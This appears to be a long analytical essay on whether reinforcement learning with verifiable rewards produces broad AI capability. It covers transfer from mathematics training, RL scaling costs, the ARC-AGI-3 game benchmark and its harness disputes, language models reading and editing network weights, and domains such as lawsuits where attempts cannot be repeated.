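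This explanation requires the model to know how to chain the skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) tests this with chains of small algebra problems, each using the result of the one before. After first seeing worked examples of two-problem chains, models improved greatly through RL on chains of three to five problems. Models that had mastered the separate skills but had seen no chained examples did not improve at all. However, *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites an experiment in which RL taught a model to combine skills it had only separately. What a model needs before RL therefore seems to depend on the setting.

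A stronger teacher can also supply what the base model lacks. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a better model's written solutions had a higher pass@k than its base at every k they tried. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines a teacher's guidance on problems at the edge of the model's ability with subsequent RL to consolidate the result, and reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256. As with machine-made environments, though, this help is not available for a leading laboratory's best model.

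Greater reliability is what matters to someone who wants a refund processed, because nobody will sort through 256 attempts to find the good one. It is less reassuring for the bet that RL in many environments will produce skills that carry over to untrained work. If RL mostly makes existing abilities reliable, a model's breadth comes from pretraining, and RL in a thousand environments will not produce a skill for which pretraining provided no basis.

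### From mathematics to other work

The cleanest experiments on far transfer train a model on one subject and test it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 published reasoning models and found that most of those that were good at mathematics had not improved correspondingly elsewhere. The models differed in too many ways to isolate the cause, so they trained their own versions of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same set of mathematics problems. They trained one version by RL, with a reward for correct answers, and another by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce worked solutions word for word. The solutions came from a larger Qwen model.

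| Test | Before training | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

SFT and RL taught mathematics about equally well, but SFT damaged programming and instruction-following, while RL improved programming and left instruction-following intact. A likely reason is that RL reinforces the model's own attempts, so it changes the model less. Huan and colleagues found that RL shifted next-token probabilities much less than SFT did. On mathematics problems, RL mostly affected connecting words such as "but" and "so", while SFT also changed many words unrelated to the task.

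The size of the transfer is harder to judge. Huan and colleagues measure it by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. For the RL model, this ratio is about 80% on other reasoning tests and 29% on tests that need little reasoning. But in each group, a single test with a very low starting score accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the relative gain: ACPBench in the first and CoQA in the second. A model fresh from pretraining can score 10% on a test because its answers are rambling or in the wrong format, and any training that fixes this will raise the score a lot. That would also explain why SFT and RL raised the ACPBench planning score almost equally. The 11-point gain in programming is better evidence that reasoning transferred.

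Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same mathematics problems and added a second base model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. RL raised both models' mathematics scores, but on many other tests the scores of Qwen and Gemma moved in opposite directions. SFT lowered Gemma's scores on every test outside mathematics, probably in part because the worked solutions came from a Qwen model and were a poor fit for Gemma. RL still looks safer than SFT, but improvement in the trained subject does not reliably predict how scores change in other subjects.

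To explain this, Cheng and colleagues divide an attempt into choosing a strategy z and carrying it out. The pass rate on a problem x is then

R(x) = Σ π(z | x) × R(x, z)

where π(z | x) is the probability of choosing strategy z, R(x, z) is the chance of success with it, and the sum runs over the strategies that are valid for x. RL raises the probability of the strategies that earned rewards in training, and this preference spreads to problems that look similar to the model. If mathematics training favours deriving an answer over searching through the possibilities, the model will do better on a physics question that calls for a derivation. On a puzzle that only a search can solve, it may do worse than before, although it has not lost the ability to search.

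Their comparison of solutions fits this account. After RL, the 14-billion-weight model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the question. This doesn't prove that the strategies were new, because a strategy the base model uses 2% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 72% of the time. The mathematical model can't be used to tell whether they were new either, because it assumes a fixed set of strategies from the start.

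Agents that act over many steps show a similar pattern. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) studies an 8-billion-parameter model that works by typing commands into a computer. After RL, the model still rarely used the skills it had rarely used before, and it still tended to use the same skills together. It seems to have improved by choosing and combining skills better for each task.

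These experiments show far transfer only in a limited sense, because mathematics and programming tests differ in subject but both consist of complete questions with definite answers. None of the experiments tests whether the same training helps a model run a negotiation or notice that a client has asked for the wrong thing.

### Longer tasks

A model's errors add up over a long task, as a learned simulator's do. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes only about 37% of 100-step tasks without a mistake, and almost no 1,000-step tasks. But in most real work some errors can be fixed, so this doesn't rule out long tasks. A programmer, for example, can see a test fail and fix the code.

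Let e be the chance of an error at each step and r the share of errors that the model notices and repairs. If errors are independent, the chance of finishing n steps is

(1 − e(1 − r))^n

If a model makes an error on 1% of steps (e = 1%) and repairs 90% of those errors (r = 90%), it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time and 1,000 steps about 37% of the time. Repairing nine in ten errors lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate, just as cutting the error rate to a tenth would.

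RLVR can in principle teach a model to recover from mistakes, because an attempt that goes wrong and is then corrected earns the full reward. It works best where mistakes are visible, as when code fails a test. Misreading a clause in a contract produces no such signal, and the model may base its next fifty steps on the misreading. Errors of this kind are not independent, and a model that has learned to recover in programming may have a much lower r in legal work.

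Experiments show some transfer to longer problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of existing problems into two-part problems, trains models on these, and tests the models on three-part problems. A 4-billion-weight model scored 69% after this training, compared with 40% after training on the original single problems. A 30-billion-weight model scored 78%, compared with 58%. However, the increase from two parts to three is much smaller than the increase from an hour's work to a month's.

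Patel doubts that training on short tasks will produce skill at long ones, partly because of a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel quotes from an interview in which he and Amodei discussed why models get worse when their context window fills up. Amodei said that if developers train at a short context length and serve the model at a long one, "maybe you get these degradations". Patel infers that RL on short tasks doesn't necessarily generalize to long ones, though he allows that he may be reading too much into the remark. He also asks how training on office tasks could prepare a model to build a business from scratch.

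Amodei was talking about the amount of text a model processes at once, which is different from the length of a task. Answering one question about a 700-page contract takes a huge context but few steps. Fixing a hundred small bugs takes many steps, but a harness that saves notes and clears the window can keep the context short. A model could therefore handle long contexts badly because it wasn't trained on them, and still be able to pursue a goal for a week. The last step of the argument also moves from longer tasks to a new domain, but a failure to transfer to longer tasks is only weak evidence about transfer to a new domain.

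Khatri and colleagues provide better support for Patel's conclusion. When they let a model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt in training instead of 14,000, it learned more slowly at first but ended up better, both on the kind of problem it was trained on and on separate tests. Together with the results on three-part problems, this suggests that skill carries over to somewhat longer tasks, but that developers will still have to train on long ones, where each attempt takes more computation.

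### Buying breadth with computing power

If transfer is weak, a laboratory could try to make up for it with more training. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel complains that people borrow the prestige of pretraining's smooth trends to defend RLVR, for which he knew of no well-fitted public trend. Khatri and colleagues had in fact published one two months earlier, after experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They found that the pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve as the training compute C grows:

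R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In an invented example with R₀ = 30%, A = 60% and B = 2, which is close to some of the values they fitted, the pass rate at C_mid is 45%. Ten times as much compute raises it to 59.7%, and another tenfold increase adds less than 0.3 percentage points. In their largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the result at 100,000.

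When a model's score is near the ceiling, a laboratory has to raise the ceiling to improve the model much further. Khatri and colleagues found several ways to do this. In one experiment, calculating the model's output probabilities with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger model passed the final score of an 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much RL compute. Many other changes only made training reach the same ceiling sooner.

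These curves describe near transfer, because the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. With small batches of problems, scores on outside tests stopped rising while the score on the collection's own problems kept rising, so a laboratory that tracked only the collection's score would have kept training for gains that did not carry over. Cheng and colleagues tried to extend such curves to other subjects. Predictions for mathematics held up when they nearly doubled the compute, but those for programming and planning were much less reliable.

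Large laboratories report no ceiling so far on gains from RL. Microsoft AI (2026) describes gains that continued over many thousands of steps and were log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in training added about the same number of points. Meta also describes Muse Spark's progress as log-linear. However, Cheng and colleagues show that the middle of an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from a log-linear trend, so the gains may still flatten with more training.

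Even without a ceiling, steady gains per tenfold increase in compute can become too expensive to pursue. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), derives his million-fold figure from OpenAI's charts for its o1 model. Letting the model use 100 times as much compute to answer raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Increasing its RL training 100 times raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. Since that is about half the gain, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL training. Ord then uses two earlier estimates that 1,000 times as much compute for answering is worth about as much as 100 times as much pretraining, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. Because RL needs twice as many factors of ten, matching that step would take a million times as much RL training.

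The first increases in RL added little to the total cost of training because RL began as about 1% of it. A chart from xAI suggested that RL cost as much as pretraining for Grok 4. Ord calculates that from that point, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost by 5.5, and later ones by almost ten.

One reply is that the comparison undervalues RL, since RL lets a model benefit from long reasoning. Ord agrees that this was RL's largest contribution, and estimates that o1 could use reasoning about 30 times as long. But users pay for longer reasoning every time, whereas a laboratory pays for training once. A second reply is that better training methods could change an estimate drawn from a few early charts. More precise arithmetic raised Khatri and colleagues' ceiling without a larger training run, and better tasks could do the same. In the study of terminal agents, training on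 a filtered set of environments produced gains 30% larger on one benchmark, and 106% larger on another, than training on the full collection. The log-linear results from Meta and Microsoft don't refute Ord, however, because his estimate also assumes a log-linear trend.

There is also reason to expect smaller gains from each further tenfold increase in RL compute. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model may write a million tokens for that one bit on the hardest tasks it can now do. If this inefficiency were constant, RL would need a lot of compute but would improve at the same rate with each tenfold increase. However, the inefficiency grows as tasks get longer, because the same compute then produces fewer pass-or-fail results.

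Ord's million-fold figure is for a general improvement through RL alone. The cost of training for many separate occupations would grow only in proportion to their number. A thousand runs of 100,000 GPU-hours, one for each occupation, would cost $300 million at an assumed $3 per hour, less than laboratories already consider spending on environments. That estimate assumes a small model and short mathematics problems. If a frontier model practising day-long tasks needed 1,000 times as much compute per occupation, the cost would be $300 billion. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together and saw steady progress in both, so the occupations could at least share a model. The laboratory would still need a replayable environment for each occupation.

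## Adapting to environments unlike those humans face

If a model could enter an unfamiliar environment and work out the rules there, its developer would not need a replayable environment for every occupation. The fourth premise of the bet is that the model can do this. How hard this is depends on how unfamiliar the environment is.

In the mildest case, the content is new but the rules are known. For example, a model that has practised refunds in a simulated shop might have to refund an order it has never seen, under the same shop rules.

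In a harder case, the rules are new, but human intuitions still help to find them. Someone who opens an unfamiliar puzzle game without instructions will guess that a patch of colour that moves as one piece is an object, that walls block it, and that something on the screen is worth reaching. Most of these guesses will be right, and the player will correct the others within a few minutes.

In the hardest case, which I will call an alien environment, those intuitions are useless or misleading. Suppose a program shuffles the cells of the same puzzle game's screen by a fixed rule before showing it. The moving object now appears as flickering in scattered cells, and a player sees only noise, although the underlying game is the same and a patient statistician could recover the original picture.

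### How much people rely on intuition

Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured this reliance in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a simple platform game with ladders, a key and dangers to avoid, and gave it to people without instructions. They then redrew the game. One version replaced the recognizable pictures with plain blocks of colour, and another made dangerous things look attractive. Other versions hid which parts of the screen were objects, or made things that behaved alike look different.

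People finished the original game in about two minutes, but they needed more than twenty when a redrawn version hid enough of the familiar visual cues. The most general expectations mattered most, such as expecting the screen to contain objects and things that look alike to behave alike.

Dubey and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning program on the game. It learned much more slowly than people did, but it learned most of the redrawn versions about as easily as the original because it had started with no expectations about things like ladders. An environment that is strange to people may therefore be no harder than a familiar one for a machine.

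### Two measures of general intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that includes every environment a computer program could produce, alien or not:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent's way of acting, and the sum runs over all environments μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. An environment that takes 10 bits to specify has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 13 bits has an eighth of that. An agent gets a high score by doing well in many environments, especially simple ones.

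Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. The score also depends on the programming language. If a language had a one-symbol command for chess, chess would have an enormous weight.

Some preference for simplicity is necessary, though, because without one all agents can have the same average score. Suppose an environment has two buttons and rewards one of them on each turn. If every sequence of rewarded buttons is equally likely, any strategy is right half the time on average. Legg and Hutter's weights favour sequences with a short description, such as "always left" or "left and right in turn", so an agent that looks for patterns does better than one that doesn't.

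Even then, no agent does well in every environment. Suppose one environment has two doors, one leading to reward forever and the other to nothing, with no way back, and a second environment has the doors swapped. An agent with no information about which environment it is in cannot do well in both. For any agent that acts without randomness, one can also write an environment that runs a copy of the agent's program, predicts which button it will press, and rewards the other one. For a large language model, however, that environment's program would have to contain the model, so it would be extremely long and have practically no weight in the sum.

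François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, took a different approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill alone says little about intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with training data or build it in. His measure is how efficiently a system acquires skill, given its priors (what it knows at the start) and its experience. Leaving out most of the technical detail, the score on one task is roughly

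(skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) / (priors + experience)

and the final score is an average over a chosen range of tasks. If two programs become equally good at a card game, one after 100 hands and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent by this measure, unless its developer had built in the strategy. For general intelligence of the human kind, the range consists of tasks that people can do.

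The two measures differ most on environments unlike those humans face. Suppose the rule that shuffles the puzzle game's screen takes 20 extra bits to specify. In Legg and Hutter's sum, the shuffled game has about a millionth of the original's weight. But there are about a million 20-bit rules, so the shuffled games have about the same total weight as the original. An agent that plays the original perfectly but fails at every shuffled version therefore loses about half the available score on this family of games. Chollet's measure does not penalize those failures if people cannot play the shuffled versions either.

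ARC Prize's definition of AGI follows Chollet's, and OpenAI's charter defines it only in terms of economically valuable work. Neither definition requires a system to cope with environments that people can't handle. However, some economically valuable work involves subjects that untrained intuition doesn't fit. In quantum mechanics, where intuitions about objects mislead, physicists rely on mathematics and instruments that took generations to develop. A system that could only use these existing tools would still lack physicists' ability to develop new ones.

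### The design of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that ARC Prize released in March 2026 to test how well a system finds new rules. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can use a few keys, undo a move and, in some games, click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what these actions do or what counts as winning. The picture changes only after an action, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level of each game serves as an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The 25 public games have 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026).

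*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, says the games rely only on core knowledge, a small set of basic expectations studied in developmental psychology: that objects persist and can collide, that shapes have symmetries and an inside and outside, that things fall, that moving things keep moving, and that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters or numbers, and no conventions such as green meaning "go".

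The designers also wanted every game to be new. They checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together, which would mean the games were probably too similar. They also ruled out lucky wins by requiring that a million random actions not win any level after the first.

Ten members of the public each tried each game once, without instructions. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes. The designers considered a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, and a typical person would not solve them all.

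The scoring compares the number of actions a model takes with the number a fairly good first-time player takes. For each level that the model completes, the score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where h is the human number and a the model's. If the person took 10 actions and the model 100, the model gets 1% for the level. Thinking costs nothing, because only moves in the game count. Later levels have more weight, so in a five-level game the first counts for a fifteenth of the score and the last for a third. A model can gain a little by beating the human number on some levels, but its score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed.

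Suppose the human number is 20 actions on each of five levels. A model that takes 40 actions on every level wins the game but scores 25%, while one that takes 20 on each of the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. ARC Prize also stops a model once it uses five times the human median on a level, when completing it would earn at most 4% for that level. A low score can therefore understate a model's progress, and it isn't the share of games the model won.

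### From under 1% to 100%

The first models tested did very badly. The best score in the April version of the foundation's paper was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. (At launch, ARC Prize reported 0.25% for the same model using a stricter human baseline, the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.) For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of two later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. One common failure was a "True Local Effect, False World Model". In an invented example, a model might correctly notice that a key rotates a shape, but conclude that the goal is to line up all the shapes when it is to open a gate.

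Scores then rose very quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not stated | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | Not stated | 100.00% |

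The November figures come from ARC Prize's results page, which does not list the harness used. Its figure for GPT-6 Astra is 99.95%, close to the Provider Adapter result, so the newest scores may also come from that kind of harness. In late November the page had no column for a successor to ARC-AGI-3.

Progress has not reached every model. Inkling 2 Small, which the company Thinking Machines released in November, scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier tests, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. In the earlier tests, a system sees examples of a pattern and has to produce the next case. A system can apparently do this well and still be unable to learn how a game works by experimenting.

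### Memory or reasoning

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from the same weights, so the difference must be due to the harness. The dispute over harnesses began in July with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. When the history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part.

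OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol with a harness that kept its reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize responded that it uses one standard set-up, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair.

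By September ARC Prize was running both kinds of harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and compresses long histories. ARC Prize published Astra's results at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

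| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising Astra's reasoning effort adds 24 points to its score with the Standard harness but makes no clear difference with the Provider Adapter. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level with both harnesses, and on these it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

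These results suggest that the gap is mostly due to memory. If Astra had been unable to work out the rules, keeping its earlier reasoning would have helped little. With the Standard harness, it probably has to work out parts of the game again before each move, and extra thinking partly makes up for the lost reasoning. OpenAI saw GPT-5.6 Sol do this in July.

The Provider Adapter arguably allows a fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a minute ago. It also contains no advice about the games, unlike the hand-built harnesses that the foundation warns about in its paper. One of these, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built, up from 30.2%, but such a result is hard to interpret without knowing how much of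 the strategy came from Nvidia.

The Standard result is still informative because it shows that Astra scores much lower when it has to rely on notes it chose itself, and any job that outlasts the context window will require such notes or something better. The Next Web recommends comparing models by their Standard scores, which rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra within two months. Astra's score may already exceed what most people would get, since OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the ones Astra played.

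### What the games show

ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. It did this partly by writing each game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand for the state of the board and its plans. A note in this style might read "key 2: B → right until wall; B on G opens D". Once a model has the correct rules, it can work out a sequence of moves without acting in the game, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count this planning as actions. Schema, a research system, is built around the same idea and infers a program that represents an unknown environment.

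A system that takes few actions can still use a lot of computation. The best Provider Adapter run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. Human testers received at most $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or about $20 a game. The foundation's paper lists data, time, computation and risk as resources an intelligent system should save, but the foundation chose to measure only actions. That is the right choice in a domain where actions use more resources than thinking does. The price of computation will probably also fall.

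The larger uncertainty is in the denominator of Chollet's formula, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much relevant experience Astra had before it saw these games. The foundation's paper describes how a developer could generate many similar games and train on them until the private ones were mostly familiar. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier tests, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Gemini 3, when given a grid of numbers, named the colours that ARC puzzles assign to them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Developers also had more than a year to study ARC-AGI-3's format before Astra came out, because ARC Prize released three of the games for a preview competition in July 2025.

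If Astra did train on lookalikes, its score shows that practice in enough games of one type prepares a model for more games of that type. This would be useful to the laboratories, but it is a weaker claim than their fourth premise. If Astra did not train on lookalikes, its score is about the best evidence such a test could give for the premise. Before the rise, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. After it, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance" in a statement published in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop said there was not enough evidence for that.

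Neither possibility is strong evidence about alien environments, because the designers excluded such environments. Every game relies on core knowledge and had to be solvable by people within about twenty minutes. A system could score perfectly and still fail completely on the same games with shuffled screens.

Shuffling the screens would be an easy experiment. Zhang and colleagues would count each shuffled game as a new environment because the agent observes something different, and developers could use such games for training. The result is hard to predict. OpenAI's harness gives the model each picture as text, so two cells that touch vertically are about 64 tokens apart. A person sees immediately that these cells are neighbours, but a language model has to learn it in training. The shuffle might hurt the model's performance less than a person's, or the model might rely as heavily as a person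 does on ideas about objects, which it absorbed from human writing.

### Reading and editing a network's weights

Researchers have already given language models the weights of other neural networks, which look to people like long lists of alien numbers, such as −0.180 and 0.191. A specialist would struggle to tell from them what a network does, according to Hindustan Times, and intuitions about objects and goals don't help. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi of MIT and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra could read such numbers, repair faulty networks and write new ones.

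The most striking result in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model with 0.8 billion weights. Astra could inspect the weights and had a budget of 50 runs on practice problems. It found that the model tended to repeat itself until it reached its token limit. Each layer of the model adds a vector (a list of numbers) to a running total that later layers use. Astra traced the repetition to one direction that layers 15 and 19 were adding to this total, and subtracted that direction from 64 columns of weights in each of those layers. This changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of those in the model.

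The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Most of the gain came from a fall in the share of answers that hit the token limit, from 93.0% to 33.1%. A model that is cut off in 93% of its answers can hardly score much above 7%, however much mathematics it knows. Astra fixed this fault, which had hidden the model's existing ability, without teaching it any mathematics.

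Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the same model's score from 6.7% to 51.4% with 10 practice runs and to 58.1% with 50. This time, Claude changed the last step, where the model chooses its next token, rather than removing a direction inside the network. It made the choice more random, which helps a model escape from a loop, and adjusted how likely the model was to write "Wait" or the marker that ends its reasoning.

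Kundu then tested the added randomness alone, which raised the score to about 21%, roughly a third of the gain. A user can get much the same effect without reading any weights, by changing a setting called temperature. None of Claude's edits helped another small model, which rarely looped, and Astra had also failed on it. The method fixed one conspicuous fault twice, which falls short of a general ability to improve networks.

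A program that is not a language model can also repair a network by editing its weights. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) mentions an optimization method, designed from Astra's published logs, that beat Astra's repair of a language model while running the network fewer times. A higher score after an edit therefore doesn't show that the editor understood the weights.

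Tests in which a model only reads the weights are more direct. Astra identified the game that each of four small networks had learned to play. In every attempt that Takehi and colleagues reported, it also recognized the shapes drawn by three image generators and the language each of three text models was trained on. But it could not tell from weights alone which of two models was sycophantic, meaning inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

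Kundu's results for Claude are more mixed. He used new networks, more attempts and grading rules written in advance. Claude recognized all ten untrained networks as untrained and picked out the sycophantic model in all six runs. It named three of four Atari games, with 14 correct answers in 20 attempts. But when Kundu asked which language a text model had learned, Claude answered "English" all 15 times, although some of the models had learned Python or Japanese in Latin letters instead. For image generators that drew circles, squares or triangles, it guessed handwritten digits in 11 of 21 runs. Handwritten digits are a very common exercise for small networks, so one would guess them without looking at the weights.

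Network size also seems to matter. The tractor paper cites a study in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) concludes that the model it tested is better described as combining local arithmetic with prior expectations than as following a computation through the network.

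Writing a network from nothing may require less understanding than it seems to. In a single reply and without tools, Astra wrote the 20,486 weights of a network that plays a version of the video game Breakout. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that this network scored 517, against 25 for one of the same design after 500 million steps of ordinary training. On another game, Seaquest, the trained network scored higher, with 88.9 points to 53.1 for Astra's. Astra had the rules and source code of these games, so it could work out a good strategy and then translate it into weights. Kundu found that every control network Claude repaired or wrote from nothing implements a textbook method.

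Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University, told Hindustan Times that Astra probably acquired these abilities only because its training data included earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. This is plausible because, as Kundu notes, locating and editing specific computations in a network was already established practice, and Astra's repair resembles a method published in 2024 for removing a behaviour by deleting a single direction. The objection is hard to test because nobody outside OpenAI can check the training data.

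If Barez is right, the weights are unintuitive to humans but familiar to Astra, which has read what researchers have written about them. The result is still not trivial, since human specialists also learn from earlier papers and few of them could write a working network number by number. But if Astra already knew the rules, the task is closer to handling new content under known rules than to discovering rules that no person has described. A harder test would use a type of network that no paper describes and require the model to find out by experiment what the numbers do.

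Experiments of this kind also bring back the problem of search. *WeightBench* (2026) points out that studies of weight editing give models very different levels of access, from the weights alone to code and feedback on how the network behaves. In *Self-WSP* (2026), a small model proposes edits to its own weights and can try several in each round. With enough trials, a system can keep whatever raises the score on practice problems without understanding why it works. Failed edits do little harm when they are made to a copy of a small network, because each one takes a few seconds of computing and leaves the original intact.

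## Domains where attempts cannot be repeated cheaply

A lawyer cannot practise on a copy of a court case. The court hears the case once, the result may take a year or more, and a badly chosen question to a witness stays on the record. Checking the result is not the obstacle, because anyone can see who won once the court has ruled.

A domain is checkable if someone can find out reliably and at low cost whether an attempt succeeded. It is replayable if a developer can restore the same situation and have a model attempt it many times in parallel, which Patel calls "grindable". A domain can have either property without the other:

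| | Replayable | Not replayable |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable | Code with unit tests | A court case: the verdict is clear, but the court hears the case once |
| Hard to check | Prose drafts judged by taste: a model can write a thousand, but readers disagree about them | Founding a company: the result takes years, depends partly on luck, and can be a success by one standard and a failure by another |

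Tasks vary in how easily attempts can be repeated. A plant breeder can test a new wheat on a thousand plots at once but has to wait a season for the harvest. Amazon's checkout page responds within a second, but models have to practise on a copy of it. A lawsuit is slow, and nobody can make a copy of it for models to practise on.

### Patel's argument

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asks why models have improved more slowly at using a computer than at mathematics and programming, even though a program can easily check whether a model has ordered the right item. His main answer is that computer use was hard to replay, and he builds a general argument from this.

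He assumes that current training needs many attempts at the same situation. This is true of GRPO, which compares each attempt with the average of its group. Other reinforcement learning methods train a second network to predict the reward and compare each attempt with that prediction. Ten thousand different lawsuits could then serve as training data, even though none repeats. The drawback is noise, since a case may go better than predicted either because the lawyer argued well or because the prediction didn't account for the other side being badly prepared. His assumption is therefore too strong for reinforcement learning as a whole, but it describes the methods behind much of the recent progress fairly well.

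The other premise is that much valuable work cannot be reset or copied. Patel's examples include building a business, winning court cases and trading profitably. But such jobs arguably consist largely of smaller tasks that a developer can copy. A lawsuit involves searching for precedents, drafting motions and reading thousands of documents, and a model can practise all of these. The remaining decisions, such as whether to accept a settlement from an opponent who seems to be running out of money, depend on particular people and on what has already happened. It is unclear how much of a lawyer's value lies in those decisions.

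Patel concludes that models need far better sample efficiency, meaning that they must learn much more from each attempt. But this only follows if a model has to learn the skill from the work itself. It might instead learn it from books, from practice in other domains, or from what it observes during the case. Patel responds that in many domains the relevant information exists only in the work itself, and the disagreement is mostly about this claim.

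### What one result can teach

Suppose a model founds a company and afterwards learns only whether the company succeeded. If the chance of success is p, this result carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. H(p) is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and about 0.08 bits at 1%. Someone who founded a company every year for forty years, with a 10% chance of success each time, would get less than 19 bits from the results. Picking one token out of a language model's vocabulary takes about 16.

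Toby Ord made the general argument in 2025, in the essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative mentioned earlier. He quotes the writer Steve Newman, who pointed out that a model practising month-long projects would learn one bit a month. By comparison, Ord estimates that pretraining still provides about 3 bits per token late in training.

Individual results can differ greatly from these averages. At a pass rate of 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits of information and a failure only about 0.01. In a debate collected by jeffhernandez1995 (2025), the researcher Rishabh Agarwal argued that a rare success should therefore change a model's weights more than a common one. In reply to the general argument, another researcher, Susan Zhang, argued that the limit comes from giving a single pass-or-fail reward at the end, and that rewards for intermediate steps can carry more information as attempts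 get longer.

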